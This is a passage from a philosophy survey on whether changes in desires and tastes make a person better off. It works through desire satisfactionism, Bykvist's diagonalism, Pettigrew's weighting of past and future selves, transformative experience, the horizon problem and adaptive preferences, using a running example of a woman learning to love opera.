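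Forrester argues that an ordinary thought about changing desires leads to the conclusion that it is best to want what you already have. Suppose you could acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking. If we judge each change by the desire it would produce, both look good, and it seems reasonable to break the tie in favour of woodworking because that desire is easier to satisfy. But if easily satisfied desires are better, desires that are already satisfied are best. Judging by the desires a person starts with avoids this conclusion but makes almost any change look like a loss. Bykvist and Richard Pettigrew, among others, have looked for a better rule.

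Steven's Drug C works like a desire machine with a single setting. Heathwood holds that adjusting desires to the world is as good as adjusting the world to desires. Anyone who agrees has to explain what goes wrong when the machine adjusts all of a person's desires, or accept that nothing does. Forrester notes that desire satisfactionists could accept that nothing goes wrong and explain away our reaction, as some hedonists do with the experience machine.

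After the operation, a person wants every injustice that occurs, which makes her a worse person, and Forrester says she is pitiable because of the kind of person she has become. Subjectivists could therefore explain our pity without saying she is worse off, since they can distinguish that from being a worse person. But this can't be the whole explanation. If the machine made someone want only the harmless things that happen to her, and she sat contentedly in a chair until she died, most of us would still not want this for a friend.

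### Would coherence keep anyone out?

A subjectivist could try to reject the machine without judging any desire by an outside standard. Hume thought that no desire is more reasonable than another, but some of his followers accept that a person's desires should at least fit together. For example, she shouldn't want both a thing and its opposite, or want something she knows is impossible. She should want the means to her ends, and her desires should match her desires about what to desire. A change would then be rational if it moved her towards *conative reflective equilibrium*, where her desires are as coherent as possible. Such changes are usually small and grow out of the desires she already has. The machine replaces most of her desires at once, so she shouldn't enter.

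This would explain why the man who wants to be taller has a reason to stop wanting it, since he knows it is impossible. But Forrester has three objections to using this explanation as a reply to the desire machine.

New observations help people bring their beliefs into equilibrium, but it is unclear what plays that role for desires. In earlier work, Dorsey suggested "value data", meaning people's judgements about the quality of a life based on living it. But someone who has been through the machine would judge her new life to be excellent. Each person also has only one life to report on, which is little evidence for deciding what to want next.

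Forrester's next objection is that judging desires by their coherence gives the wrong answers in other cases. An adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of the ones she had at five, but she hasn't gone wrong by growing up. Someone with no desires is perfectly coherent, though she would benefit from gaining some. And Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires. A defender might answer that people grow up by small steps, each of which makes sense given the last. But then a slow desire machine, which changed one desire a week and kept the rest coherent, might pass the test too.

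The remaining objection is that coherence implies at most that a person *ought not* to enter, not that she would be worse off if she did, since more of her desires would be satisfied after the operation. This gap is a serious problem for Forrester, who assumes that people prudentially ought to do what would make them better off. Goodsism has the same gap, because Dorsey grants that Faith would be just as well off with the pill. Both views need to explain how doing what is best for you could be imprudent. Dorsey can at least point to something that Faith wants and would give up. A mismatch between a person's old and new desires seems, by itself, a weaker reason to refuse a better life.

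### Weighting desires by fit

Forrester's own proposal is that desires, like fear, admiration and belief, can be *fitting* or unfitting. Fear is fitting if its object could harm you, and belief is fitting if it is true. Forrester thinks that to desire something is to represent it as good, so a desire is fitting to the extent that its object is desirable. The more fitting a satisfied desire is, the more well-being it provides. In symbols, the simplest version would be

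W = f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + f₃s₃ + …

where each term stands for one satisfied desire, s is its strength and f is its fit, from 0 to 1. Suppose Clara has three desires before she enters the machine and three afterwards:

| Desire | Strength | Fit | Satisfied? | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: to dance on Fridays | 4 | 0.9 | Yes | 3.6 |
| Before: for a sick friend to recover | 5 | 1 | Yes | 5 |
| Before: for her landlord to stop overcharging her | 3 | 0.8 | No | 0 |
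| After: to sit at home on Fridays | 4 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.4 |
| After: for a sick friend to recover | 5 | 1 | Yes | 5 |
| After: for her landlord to go on overcharging her | 3 | 0 | Yes | 0 |

The machine raises her total from 9 to 12 if we count only the strength of her satisfied desires, but lowers it from 8.6 to 5.4 if we weight those desires by fit.

This result is more fragile than Forrester suggests. If the machine also doubled the strength of every desire, Clara's total would be 10.8, and she should go in. A large number of extra desires could have the same effect. The machine makes her want everything that happens, including where each leaf lands in the park, and Forrester allows that satisfying an unfitting desire may be worth something. A thousand such desires, each with a strength of 1 and a fit of only 0.01, would add 10 units.

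A natural repair is to say that excess strength lowers a desire's fit. Fear can be unfitting because it is out of proportion, as when someone is terrified of a wasp, and a desire could be unfitting for the same reason. Any noticeable desire for a leaf to land on the left is too strong. Doubling every desire would then no longer make someone better off. Trivial desires could also have a fit of exactly 0, but that requires deciding which desires are trivial, and many ordinary pleasures, such as popping bubble wrap, might wrongly count as trivial.

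The proposal also conflicts with an important claim of pure subjectivism, that nothing outside a person's own attitudes makes one of her desires better than another. Forrester gives up this claim only in part, because what is fitting can differ from one individual to the next. It is fitting for Forrester's dog to want dog food, but not for Forrester. So the standard needn't rank opera above dancing for everyone.

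But what makes something fitting for Clara in particular? If her present desires do, the standard can't be used to assess changes to them. If her nature as a human being does, the theory is close to perfectionism. If the worth of the thing itself does, the theory looks like a graded version of Parfit's composite view, on which a person benefits from wanting and having what is worthwhile. A subjectivist drawn to desire theories because no one else gets to say what is good for her has reason to hesitate before accepting this theory.

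Someone who accepts the drawback gets sensible verdicts on the other cases. Arneson should refuse his pill, since mindless work is less worth wanting than a marriage. Steven should take Drug C, and Riesen can paint his house either colour. Faith may take the pill unless an astronaut's life is more desirable for her than a pilot's.

### Is opera different from the pill?

Clara, too, would be acquiring a desire she doesn't have now. On a desire theory, the evenings that satisfy it would be good for her only if she did the training, so they fail Dorsey's test, as a pilot's life does. What she loses by training still counts, because she wants to go dancing whether or not she trains. In the best row of her table, someone who applied the ban strictly to her desires would count the 100 units she loses in the first year and ignore the extra 1,900 that follow.

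This consequence seems too implausible to accept in order to rule out Faith's pill. When we introduce a friend to something she comes to love, we think we have done her a favour, even if she had never thought about it before. People who take up gardening or chess in the hope of enjoying it seem to be acting for prudential reasons. Clara is adding a taste, whereas Faith would be replacing one, and Clara will have to listen to a lot of music before her taste changes. But neither difference matters under the premise, which concerns only whether the good depends on the act.

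The ban doesn't affect every theory in this way. A hedonist's list includes future pleasures whatever Clara now likes, so the pleasure of opera can count in favour of the training. A desire satisfactionist can use Dorsey's point about combinations. If Clara already wants to be someone who loves opera and hears it often, as one of Voorhoeve's gourmands wants an ear for music, that combination is on her ordering before she starts. Even a general wish to enjoy her evenings might be enough. But a more general wish supports more changes, and this one would also support taking a pill that made her adore staying at home. And someone who had no wish of either kind would still have no reason to try anything that she didn't already want.

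Heathwood's Standard View counts all 1,900 units. On its own, however, it gives Clara no reason to prefer opera to something cheaper. Suppose the same effort would teach her to love the sound of the traffic outside her flat, which she could hear every night for free. If the new desire were as strong as a love of opera, she would do better to learn to love the traffic. Yu could point out that she probably wants a meaningful life, and that listening to traffic won't give her one. That answer works if she has that desire and it is strong enough to outweigh years of free and frequent satisfaction.

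Forrester can give the more natural answer, that opera is worth loving and traffic noise mostly isn't. This supports the training without recommending every easy desire. It doesn't tell Clara how opera compares with dancing, though, and she may not like the comparison. If an evening's worth depends partly on how desirable the music is, she could be getting less out of the dance band than she thinks, however much she wants to be there.

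## Should a change of taste be judged by the earlier or the later preferences?

Clara's present tastes count against the season, but the tastes she may acquire would count in its favour. One way to settle the conflict is to judge the season by only one of these sets of tastes.

If a change of taste is judged by the earlier preferences, few changes count as improvements. Growing up would make life steadily worse for Emily, the child who wants only cartoons and ice cream, as judged by her childhood desires. Many adults would have to conclude that their lives went wrong some time after twenty, because they no longer live as they hoped to at that age.

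Some of these clashes are only apparent. In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) observes that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. A man ordering a huge dinner wants dessert afterwards, but only if he will still want it then. If he is too full to want it, going without doesn't frustrate the desire he had when he ordered. Clara's wish to go dancing next year may be conditional in this way. If so, she has no complaint now about a future in which she stops dancing because she stops liking it. That removes an objection to the training but doesn't give her a reason to start. Ideals, moreover, usually aren't conditional on their own persistence. Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy even in a future where he has become dishonest and lazy. If Clara's conviction that evenings are for company is an ideal, she may object to a future of sitting silently in the dark, however much she would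 enjoy it.

If the later Clara is the judge, any change that makes the person approve of it will pass. This is a problem for public policy too. The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein proposed that a government may "nudge" people towards choices they would themselves judge to be good. Pettigrew (2022) explains in *Nudging for changing selves* that this test often seems to go wrong when a nudge changes what people value, because they may approve of the nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

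Judging by the later preferences also makes the best option depend on which one the person chooses. In Bykvist's example of the philosopher and the fiddler, the philosopher's life would be best only for someone who goes on to lead it. A person would have to know what she was going to do before she could know what was best, and by then she would have nothing left to decide. In the marriage case, where choosing either option leads her to prefer the other, either choice would be a mistake.

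### "I'll be glad I did it"

Clara's colleague could still tell her that she'll be glad she did it, and people often rely on this kind of reasoning. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) starts with an evening when Harman had to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She knew that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and took this as a sign that she should. Harman thinks this was good reasoning, because things would go better if she worked, which was both why she should work and why she would be glad she had.

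But people can be glad for other reasons. Harman describes a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and won't wish that she had waited. That later preference will be reasonable, even though her life would have gone much better if she had waited. But she would be making a mistake if she acted on it now, because she doesn't yet have a child to love.

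Harman traces the error to a principle she calls *Reflection for Desires*. On this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she won't then be in a worse position to know or evaluate the facts. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible. Beliefs should match the truth, which stays the same, so a better-informed future self is a kind of expert. But reasonable preferences depend partly on whom a person loves and what she is like, both of which change.

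The girl would also be glad if she waited and had a different child in her twenties. Having a baby at fourteen would still be unwise, even though she would be glad of either choice. She also shouldn't simply pick the option she would be *more* glad of. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is only just coping. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but Mary would be more intensely glad of having that child than she would ever be of deciding not to.

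Harman therefore treats future gladness as evidence, but other facts can defeat it. The gladness counts for little if it would be unreasonable, or would come from misleading information, from love for a particular person, or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. In one of her less obvious cases, someone who doesn't mind being lazy considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. The army would make them tough and respectful of authority, and they would come to value being that way. Harman thinks this is no reason to enlist.

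Clara can use the list to question her colleague. Opera lovers' gladness is good evidence if they are glad because their evenings are more absorbing than they used to be, but much weaker evidence if they are glad mainly because they can't imagine being someone who was bored by Verdi. Dorsey holds that a good that depends on a choice can't support that choice. Harman doesn't go that far, so the pleasure of opera could still count for Clara, even if her gladness were weak evidence.

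### A life judged by the person leading it

Bykvist tries to avoid choosing a single judge. He gives numbers for a dilemma like the marriage case, where a positive number means that the person favours a life, a negative number that they disfavour it, and zero that they are indifferent:

| | View of married life | View of single life |
|---|---|---|
| If they marry | −2 | 0 |
| If they stay single | 8 | 6 |

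In each row, the person prefers the life they don't have. But someone who married would dislike their life (−2), while someone who stayed single would like theirs (6), though they would like the thought of marriage even more (8). Bykvist compares −2 with 6 and concludes that staying single is better for the person. The 8 doesn't count, because it is the rating of someone who never married and never acquired the ideals that spoil the marriage.

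More exactly, let u(a, b) be the attitude that a person would have, while leading life a, towards life b as a whole. Bykvist's principle is then:

Life a is better for a person than life b if and only if u(a, a) > u(b, b).

A life is good for her if she would favour it while leading it, and bad for her if she would disfavour it. This view is often called *diagonalism* because the relevant numbers lie on the diagonal of the table. Unlike judging by the later preferences, it gives the same answer whichever life she chooses.

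One might object that the single person will spend years regretting that they never married. Bykvist replies that if they feel this regret, it is part of the life they are assessing and is already counted in the 6. If they merely think that another life would have been better, and this doesn't bother them, they are missing a good, which is different from suffering an evil.

Bykvist's principle can overrule a preference that a person would have in both lives. Suppose that if Clara never trained, she would feel indifferent to her life of dancing (0) and would rate a life of opera at −2. If she trained, she would learn to love all music, and would rate the opera life at 6 and the dancing life at 8. She would prefer the dancing life whichever she led. But she would feel indifferent while living the dancing life and happy while living the opera life, so the principle favours the training. That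 seems right, and it shows why checking whether the earlier and later selves agree is not enough.

In a more ordinary version, the numbers might be:

| | View of a life of dancing | View of a life with opera |
|---|---|---|
| If Clara never trains | 6 | 4 |
| If the training works | 6 | 9 |

The diagonal entries are 6 and 9, so the life with opera is better for her. The 4 doesn't count against that life, because it is the rating of a Clara who never learned to hear the quartet. By the same rule, an opera lover's low opinion of a life of dancing doesn't count against it. If training made Clara rate the life of dancing at 2, the comparison would still be between 6 and 9.

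The result depends on Bykvist's simplifying assumption that a person keeps the same attitudes throughout each life. Clara, however, would begin the life with opera bored by it. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, discusses Bykvist's later extension of the view, on which we judge each *period* of a life by the attitudes the person has during it. On this version, the winter Clara spends bored counts as dull and her later evenings count as wonderful, much as they do in the table of fifty evenings a year.

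Moreno objects that people can care directly about other periods of their lives. She takes an example from Thomas Nagel, in which someone loves adventure in youth and quiet in old age. Suppose the young self rates the adventurous youth at 10 and the quiet old age at −5, while the old self rates them at −3 and 7. Bykvist would count only each self's rating of its own period, the 10 and the 7. Moreno thinks this is right if the −5 just means "I would hate to live like that now." But if the young person really minds that they will live quietly later, it seems arbitrary to ignore that when judging how well their youth is going.

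Given this distinction, Clara's boredom at the opera tonight is no objection to her enjoying it in ten years. But if she hates the idea of becoming an opera lover, that is part of what she wants now, and it seems wrong to ignore it entirely.

Bykvist's principle also faces an old objection. If a pill made Clara adore sitting at home, so that she rated that life at 10, it would count as better than both dancing and opera. Bykvist has a partial defence, because he applies the principle only to attitudes that pass the tests of a good theory, such as being rational, autonomous and authentic, and attitudes that came from a pill might fail. But then those tests, rather than the principle, would distinguish good changes from bad ones, and Bykvist says that his theory doesn't deal with the creation and satisfaction of new desires.

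### What Clara can't know in advance

To use Bykvist's principle, Clara needs to know how she would feel about a life with opera while leading it. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some experiences nobody can know this beforehand.

Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say it is marvellous, and that you can't understand why until you do it. Becoming a vampire would be *epistemically transformative*, because you can learn what it is like only by becoming one, and *personally transformative*, because it would change what you care about most. Paul calls an experience transformative if it is both. Real examples may include emigrating, joining the military and having a child.

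We usually make big personal choices by imagining what each future would be like and comparing them. To do this rationally, we have to assign each possible outcome a value and weight it by its probability. If we can't know what an outcome would be like for us, we can't value it on that basis, and we also don't know what our tastes will be by then. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, concludes that it is not rational to decide either for or against having a child based on what we think it would be like.

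One reply is that people know more than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes arguments that someone can learn a fair amount about parenthood from looking after a much younger sibling, or even from raising a cat. Paul answers that anyone who learns enough in this way has already had the transformative experience. That may be true, but it suggests that many people facing a big choice know more about it than someone deciding whether to become a vampire would.

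Another reply is that a person can know an outcome's value without knowing what it is like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience that they can't describe, so it is rational to look. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, similarly argues that a woman deciding whether to become a mother can rely on what others tell her about the experience's value. Harman also considers the objection that parents' testimony is unreliable because they are glad their children exist, the problem from her earlier paper.

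Testimony is also less useful if the witnesses differ from the person they are advising. The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that people often can't be sure which group's statistics apply to them. Suppose half of those who try a season of opera come to love it, but only a tenth of those who were bored by their first three operas do. On the earlier figures, a 10% chance would justify the gamble if every evening could be a fine concert, but not if there were only ten such concerts a year. If Clara doesn't know which figure applies to her, she may not know whether the gamble is worthwhile.

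Paul also objects that a choice that shapes who you are won't be authentic if you rely on testimony instead of assigning the values yourself. She suggests choosing on the basis of *revelation*, by asking whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you will become. Callard's objection to Paul applies here too, because a wish for discovery doesn't favour one new life over another.

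Learning to love opera is a mild case at most, because Clara already knows what it is like to be absorbed in something and to grow to like a song she used to skip. Paul treats small novelties, such as a new food or a new kind of book, separately because people can try them and move on. Still, the argument should make Clara doubt the 9 in the table, which is only a guess about how someone she has never been would feel.

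### Giving each self some weight

Even if Clara could foresee both futures perfectly, she would still have to decide whose values to judge them by. Pettigrew (2018) came to this problem in *Choosing for Changing Selves* after struggling for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, knowing parenthood might change his values.

One of his examples is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than directing her own work. With her present values, conservation work would suit her and police work would frustrate her. But if she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more, and the job would then fit her very slightly better than conservation fits her now. Bykvist's principle favours joining the police, however small the difference. This is a little hard to accept, because her present values seem to deserve some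 weight.

Pettigrew gives them one. He proposes that we treat a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group, and add up their utilities after giving each self a weight:

V(option) = w₁u₁(option) + w₂u₂(option) + w₃u₃(option) + …

Here u₁ is one self's utility for the option, w₁ is that self's weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the outcome is uncertain, the person also multiplies by probabilities, as in ordinary decision theory.

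Suppose Clara has only two selves to consider, her present self with weight w and her later self with weight 1 − w. As before, staying as she is gets a score of 6 from every self. Learning to love opera gets a 4 from her present self and a 9 from the later self it creates.

Staying: 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6

Learning: 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

Learning wins when 9 − 5w > 6, which means when the present self's weight is below 0.6. Now add the pill that would make Clara adore sitting at home. Say it scores 0 for her present self, who is appalled by it, and 10 for the self it creates:

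| Weight of present self | Staying | Learning | Pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 7.5 | 7 |
| 0 | 6 | 9 | 10 |

If only the present self counts, Clara never changes, and if only the later self counts, she takes the pill. With any weight between 0.2 and 0.6, opera is the best option. The proposal's main attraction is that it gives a middle answer without relying on a list of worthwhile things.

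Uncertainty makes the training harder to justify. Suppose it has an even chance of working, and that if it fails, the later self regards the winter as wasted and scores the attempt at 5. The later self's average score is then 7, and learning scores higher overall only if the present self's weight is below a third. If the chance of success is 25% or less, learning does not score higher even when the present self is given no weight.

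### Who sets the weights?

If Clara sets the weights in October because she is the one choosing, she will be using her earlier preferences to decide how much those same preferences count. If she disliked the idea of changing, she could give her present self a weight of 0.61 and stay at home. Letting the later, opera-loving Clara set the weights would be just as partial, and she will exist only if the training goes ahead. Bricker also wanted to combine the preferences of a person's different selves into one timeless ranking, but he noticed this circularity and pointed out that a person's acts help to determine which selves she will have.

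Giving equal weight to every year of Clara's life, which may seem fairer, would lead her to take the pill and spend nearly all of those years in a chair. Over 20 years, her present year would get a weight of 0.05. Learning would score 8.75, well above 6, but the pill would score 9.5.

The weight given to a future self's preferences could instead depend on how much that self resembles the present one. This is close to Parfit's defence of caring less about the distant future, which Pettigrew discusses. An opera-loving Clara who still had her friends, her job and her dancing would count almost fully, while the self in the chair would count for much less. This fits the common feeling that the pill would replace Clara while the season would only add to her. But the rule would discourage drastic changes for the better as well as for the worse. It would give very little weight to the adult Emily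 could become, because she would be so unlike the child.

Paul objects that Pettigrew's approach treats a person's future selves as third parties. Dividing benefits among a group seems the wrong model for deciding how to live your own life. The objection has less force in Clara's case, since she can easily think of the woman enjoying *Rigoletto* in two years as herself. It is more convincing for changes so large that she couldn't think of her future self that way.

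### What does the 9 mean?

The weights are useful only if Clara's 4 and her later self's 9 are on the same scale. Learning leaves her present self 2 worse off and her later self 3 better off. If the later self's units are worth only half as much, the gain is 1.5 in the present self's units, and the present self's weight must be below about 0.43 for learning to be the better choice. The same problem arose with the wine drinkers' ratings.

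One way to fix the scale is to set each self's worst option at 0 and best at 1. If staying and learning are the only options, learning scores higher whenever the later self has more than half the weight. But this method ignores how strongly each self feels, so a Clara who was overwhelmed by opera would count the same as a Clara who slightly preferred it.

Bykvist thinks that such comparisons make sense because we make similar ones between people. We can say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath, even if we disagree about how to analyse the claim. He also suggests measuring how much each self prefers her life to something she is indifferent to, which for Clara might be an evening spent doing the laundry. This gives each self a zero point, but the steps above zero may still differ in size between the two selves.

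Pettigrew's own method matches intervals on one self's scale with intervals on another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry calls it an open question whether such methods succeed, and cites research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare as evidence that the comparisons are difficult. Rough comparisons may be enough for many choices, though. If one self would hate her life and the other would love hers, Bykvist's principle needs only a common zero point, and Pettigrew's method would favour the second life on most reasonable scales unless the present self strongly objected to it.

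### One opera at a time

These disputes matter much less when a change is small and easy to undo. If Clara goes to one more opera, her tastes will be almost the same the next morning, so it makes little difference which self judges the evening or how much weight each gets. For the same reason, the usual advice about everyday decisions still holds under Pettigrew's theory. Paul's argument doesn't apply to minor new experiences. Harman's worries about gladness have less force if Clara can still remember and sympathise with her earlier, bored self.

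The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit turned this into a policy for larger changes. She doubted that anyone could make them by rational calculation, but thought people could approach them *reasonably*, by making the break with their old life less sharp and keeping the option of returning to it. A couple might live together before they marry. Clara could buy single tickets before she commits to a season, and keep her Fridays free for dancing.

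Pettigrew gives an example of a change that seems easy to approve on all these views. Giang values seriousness in everything he reads, watches and discusses. He doesn't value frivolity, but he would like to value it a little more. His friend Gail has the balance he wants, and if he spends more time with her, his preferences will gradually become more like hers. Giang wants the change now, will probably like it later, and can see less of Gail if he doesn't like how his preferences are changing.

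Small steps can still add up to a large change. *Expanding transformative experience* (2019) argues that many transformative experiences build up over long periods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry gives the example of love. Smiling at someone, or having coffee or dinner with them, doesn't change a person's life, but decades later they may find that the relationship has reshaped everything they care about. Each of Clara's evenings could be harmless in the same way while her pleasure in dancing slowly faded, and by the fortieth opera she would be judging by different preferences from those she had when she agreed to the first. So it is worth testing whether she can return to her old tastes while that is still possible. If Clara goes dancing every month or so and still enjoys it, she hasn't yet had to choose between her earlier and later preferences.

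## When does improving someone's tastes override their own judgement of what is good for them?

So far Clara has made the decisions. She could refuse the season her colleague offered, and she can go back to dancing whenever she likes. Now suppose she does refuse, or gives up in December, and her colleague is convinced that she has made a mistake. Even if the colleague is right, Clara's mistake doesn't by itself entitle anyone else to step in. But whether she can be mistaken is the first question, because if she couldn't be wrong about her own good, nobody could improve her tastes against her judgement.

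### The authority of a person's own perspective

*Evaluative authority* is the standing of a person's own perspective to settle what is good for her. Clara's perspective sets the standard for what makes an evening good for her, which depends on what she cares about, not on what her colleague or a philosopher cares about. She can have this authority and still be wrong about many things, including whether *La bohème* will bore her.

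*Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* (Hawkins 2008) discusses subjective theories of well-being, which build a person's good entirely out of her attitudes, such as her desires or her satisfaction with her life. These theories easily explain why good lives differ so much from one person to the next. But their theorists can't stipulate which values belong in a good life, and they can discount a person's attitudes as mistaken only by a test that she would accept herself. Tests of information and logic seem to qualify, since almost everyone agrees that people judge better when they know more and reason well. If theorists instead discarded any attitude they found odd, they would be offering an objective list of what is good for people, not a subjective theory.

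### Celie and Quoyle

Hawkins argues that theorists can't keep to these restrictions and still get plausible results. Many people have limited *horizons*, meaning they can't see their own circumstances as they really are. Hawkins's main examples are characters from novels. In Alice Walker's *The Color Purple*, Celie's stepfather abuses her and then forces her to marry a man who beats her, works her like a slave and constantly tells her she is stupid and ugly. She could leave, but for years she accepts this as her lot. In E. Annie Proulx's *The Shipping News*, Quoyle grows up as the outcast of an unloving family and marries Petal Bear, who steals from him, insults him and disappears for weeks with other men. He adores her, and mourns her even though she died while leaving him.

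A theory of well-being based on people's actual desires would imply that Celie benefits from staying with her husband and Quoyle from spending more time with Petal Bear. Theories of life satisfaction do little better. The philosopher L. W. Sumner treats happiness as a stable attitude that combines a feeling of fulfilment with a judgement that one's life meets one's standards. Celie isn't happy in this sense, and she desperately wants the beatings to stop. But she expects very little because she believes she is worthless, so she probably thinks her life is much less bad than it is. This matters because a theory of well-being has to rank bad lives as well as identify good ones.

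Lack of information may not fully explain how Celie and Quoyle judge what is good for them. Celie knows that some women leave violent husbands, and Quoyle knows that he could get a divorce and change the lock. Celie does lack detail, such as how a woman on her own would manage and how talented a seamstress she is. But Hawkins thinks that even if she knew all this, she might judge badly, because a sense of worthlessness is partly a feeling, and feelings don't always change with the facts. Talented people with low self-esteem can spend years in therapy despite many successes. A fully informed Celie could see that another life would be happier and still not think it better for *her*, if she felt she didn't deserve it.

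Values can also limit which lives a person will accept. Hawkins develops the economist Amartya Sen's example of a dominated housewife, imagining that she is exhausted, often lonely, and hungry because the men and boys in her community eat as they wish. Suppose she learns in detail about healthier and more pleasant lives elsewhere. If she valued subservience only because she believed that women were less intelligent, the facts could change her mind. But if she thinks that obeying her husband is simply a woman's place, she can take in the information and still reject those lives as improper. She may also want a pleasant life and now see that she can't have one while remaining subservient, but nothing guarantees that she will choose it.

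What Hawkins calls the *horizon problem* is that some evaluative attitudes seem to need correcting, but the people who hold them wouldn't recognise the change as a correction. Anyone who makes the change seems to rely on a standard those people don't share.

### Values a person would have resisted

Learning where a value came from can weaken it. Hawkins describes a scene from Deepa Mehta's film *Water*, about Hindu widows in the 1930s who must live in poverty and beg for food. A young man tells Shakuntala, an older widow, that these rules have no deep religious basis and that people invented them to save families the cost of supporting widows. She is shocked, and by the end of the film she asks him to help a seven-year-old widow escape.

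Similarly, on Sumner's theory, a person's satisfaction with her life shows that she is doing well only if it is informed and autonomous, meaning that the values behind it are authentically hers. Sumner favours something like the philosopher John Christman's test, on which a value is not authentic if the person would have resisted acquiring it had she been able to reflect and paid attention to what was happening. The test should appeal to subjectivists, because it makes the person herself the judge.

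Hawkins objects that what someone would resist depends on the values she already has. Suppose that as a girl, the housewife trusted her loving parents. They forbade her to talk to a neighbouring group with different views about women, and sent her to a school that taught subservience every day and severely punished girls who thought for themselves. She would have resisted this education if she had already believed in open inquiry. Because she didn't, she could have seen clearly how it was shaping her and still gone along with it. Her values would then pass Christman's test, and they would keep shaping her judgement as an adult, however much she learned.

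A better test of authenticity might give the right answer about the school. But Hawkins also argues that authentic attitudes can be as bad for people as inauthentic ones. In another version of Quoyle's childhood, he isn't abused but is unusually sensitive to rejection, a fairly common trait that Hawkins treats as inborn and not as an illness. His parents favour good-looking, assertive people. Quoyle, who is shy and awkward, wants their approval so badly that he adopts their standard, keeps failing to meet it, and ends up loathing himself as much as the abused Quoyle did. A less sensitive boy would have kept his self-esteem in the same childhood. Nobody brainwashed this Quoyle, and his low opinion of himself comes partly from his own nature, so it is hard to call it alien to him.

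Requiring the judge to have a healthy level of self-esteem would make the test largely circular, because we mostly decide what level is healthy by asking whether people's choices are bad for them, which is what the test was meant to settle.

### What would an idealised Celie want?

All these tests are versions of a more general idea, that what is good for a person is what she would want under better conditions. In the version Hawkins takes from Peter Railton, we ask what an improved Celie would want for the actual Celie in her situation. People do this in a small way when they ask themselves what they will think after a night's sleep. The idea also explains how Clara's present preferences could be mistaken even if her colleague is not the judge of them.

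Deciding how much to improve Celie is difficult. If we give her only facts and logic, she may still feel worthless and advise herself to stay. If we also give her self-respect and a hatred of servitude, she will advise herself to leave, but largely because of what we chose to add.

Critics such as Connie Rosati and David Sobel have questioned whether one person could have full information. A fully informed Clara would have to know first-hand what it is like to have loved opera for thirty years, and also what it is like never to have heard any. It is unclear how one person could know both. If she did, she would be so unlike the actual Clara that the actual Clara could reasonably ask why that person's preferences should count.

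Hawkins suggests that subjectivists give less authority to a person's current perspective. They should still insist that a good life must be one the person would appreciate while living it. But they needn't say that someone in a bad life must already be able to recognise that it is bad or see what a better one would be like. The housewife would appreciate a healthier and less lonely life if she were living it with values that suited it, even if nobody can justify it to her in terms she now accepts.

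This is close to Bykvist's principle, and the pill that makes Clara adore staying at home is a problem for it too, since she would appreciate that life from the inside. Hawkins can reply that inner appreciation is necessary for a good life but not sufficient, but then we need to know what else is required. The housewife's case is convincing because she is already hungry, exhausted and lonely, and her values stop her from giving this enough weight. Clara isn't suffering and enjoys the dance band, so her colleague can only point to pleasures she would have if she were different. That seems a much weaker basis for overruling someone than pain she already feels.

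### Sour grapes

The housewife may also have an adaptive preference, formed because nothing better seemed available. The term comes from Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster uses the fox to raise a problem for utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. They would have to say that the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he believed he couldn't have them, so his indifference can hardly justify keeping them from him.

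Elster doesn't condemn every adjustment to circumstances. In *character planning*, a person knows that her options are limited and deliberately shapes her wants to suit them. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn 2011) shows how hard it is to say exactly how this differs from sour grapes. The difference can't just be that the fox's change is unconscious, because people don't consciously plan to become hungry or sleepy either. Elster also says that drives produce sour grapes, whereas meta-preferences guide character planning. Colburn replies with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a wife has a strong desire not to wash the dishes and a strong meta-preference not to have such disobedient desires. If she suppresses her dislike of washing up, a meta-preference has reshaped her taste, but that meta-preference may itself be an adaptation to a society with little room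 for independent women.

Colburn's test is whether the influence is *covert*, meaning that it explains the preference only while the person doesn't know about it. The fox can't think "I find these grapes sour because I can't reach them" and go on sincerely finding them sour. But a dancer with ruined knees can say openly that she is learning to love choral singing because she can still sing, and the plan works just as well. Colburn thinks covert influence is bad because it undermines autonomy, since a person influenced this way isn't deciding for herself what is valuable. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, instead argues that character planning leaves a person with a coherent structure of preferences, while sour grapes does not.

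Neither test measures how well off a person is. A man might unconsciously lose interest in a career he could never have had and be happier for it, while someone in a miserable job might knowingly teach herself to expect nothing better. Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and uses the agent's own appraisal to separate the good ones from the bad. This works well for the dancer who takes up singing. But the wife in Friedman's example would presumably approve of her own obedience, so this approach seems to bring back the horizon problem.

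Some adaptive preferences may involve a mistake that we can identify without asking whether the person approves. According to *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, people sometimes change what their reasons mean. For example, a man who wanted a new job because it would be challenging might decide, after the firm rejects him, that his current job is the challenging one because sitting through its meetings takes patience.

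### Bad to acquire, good to keep

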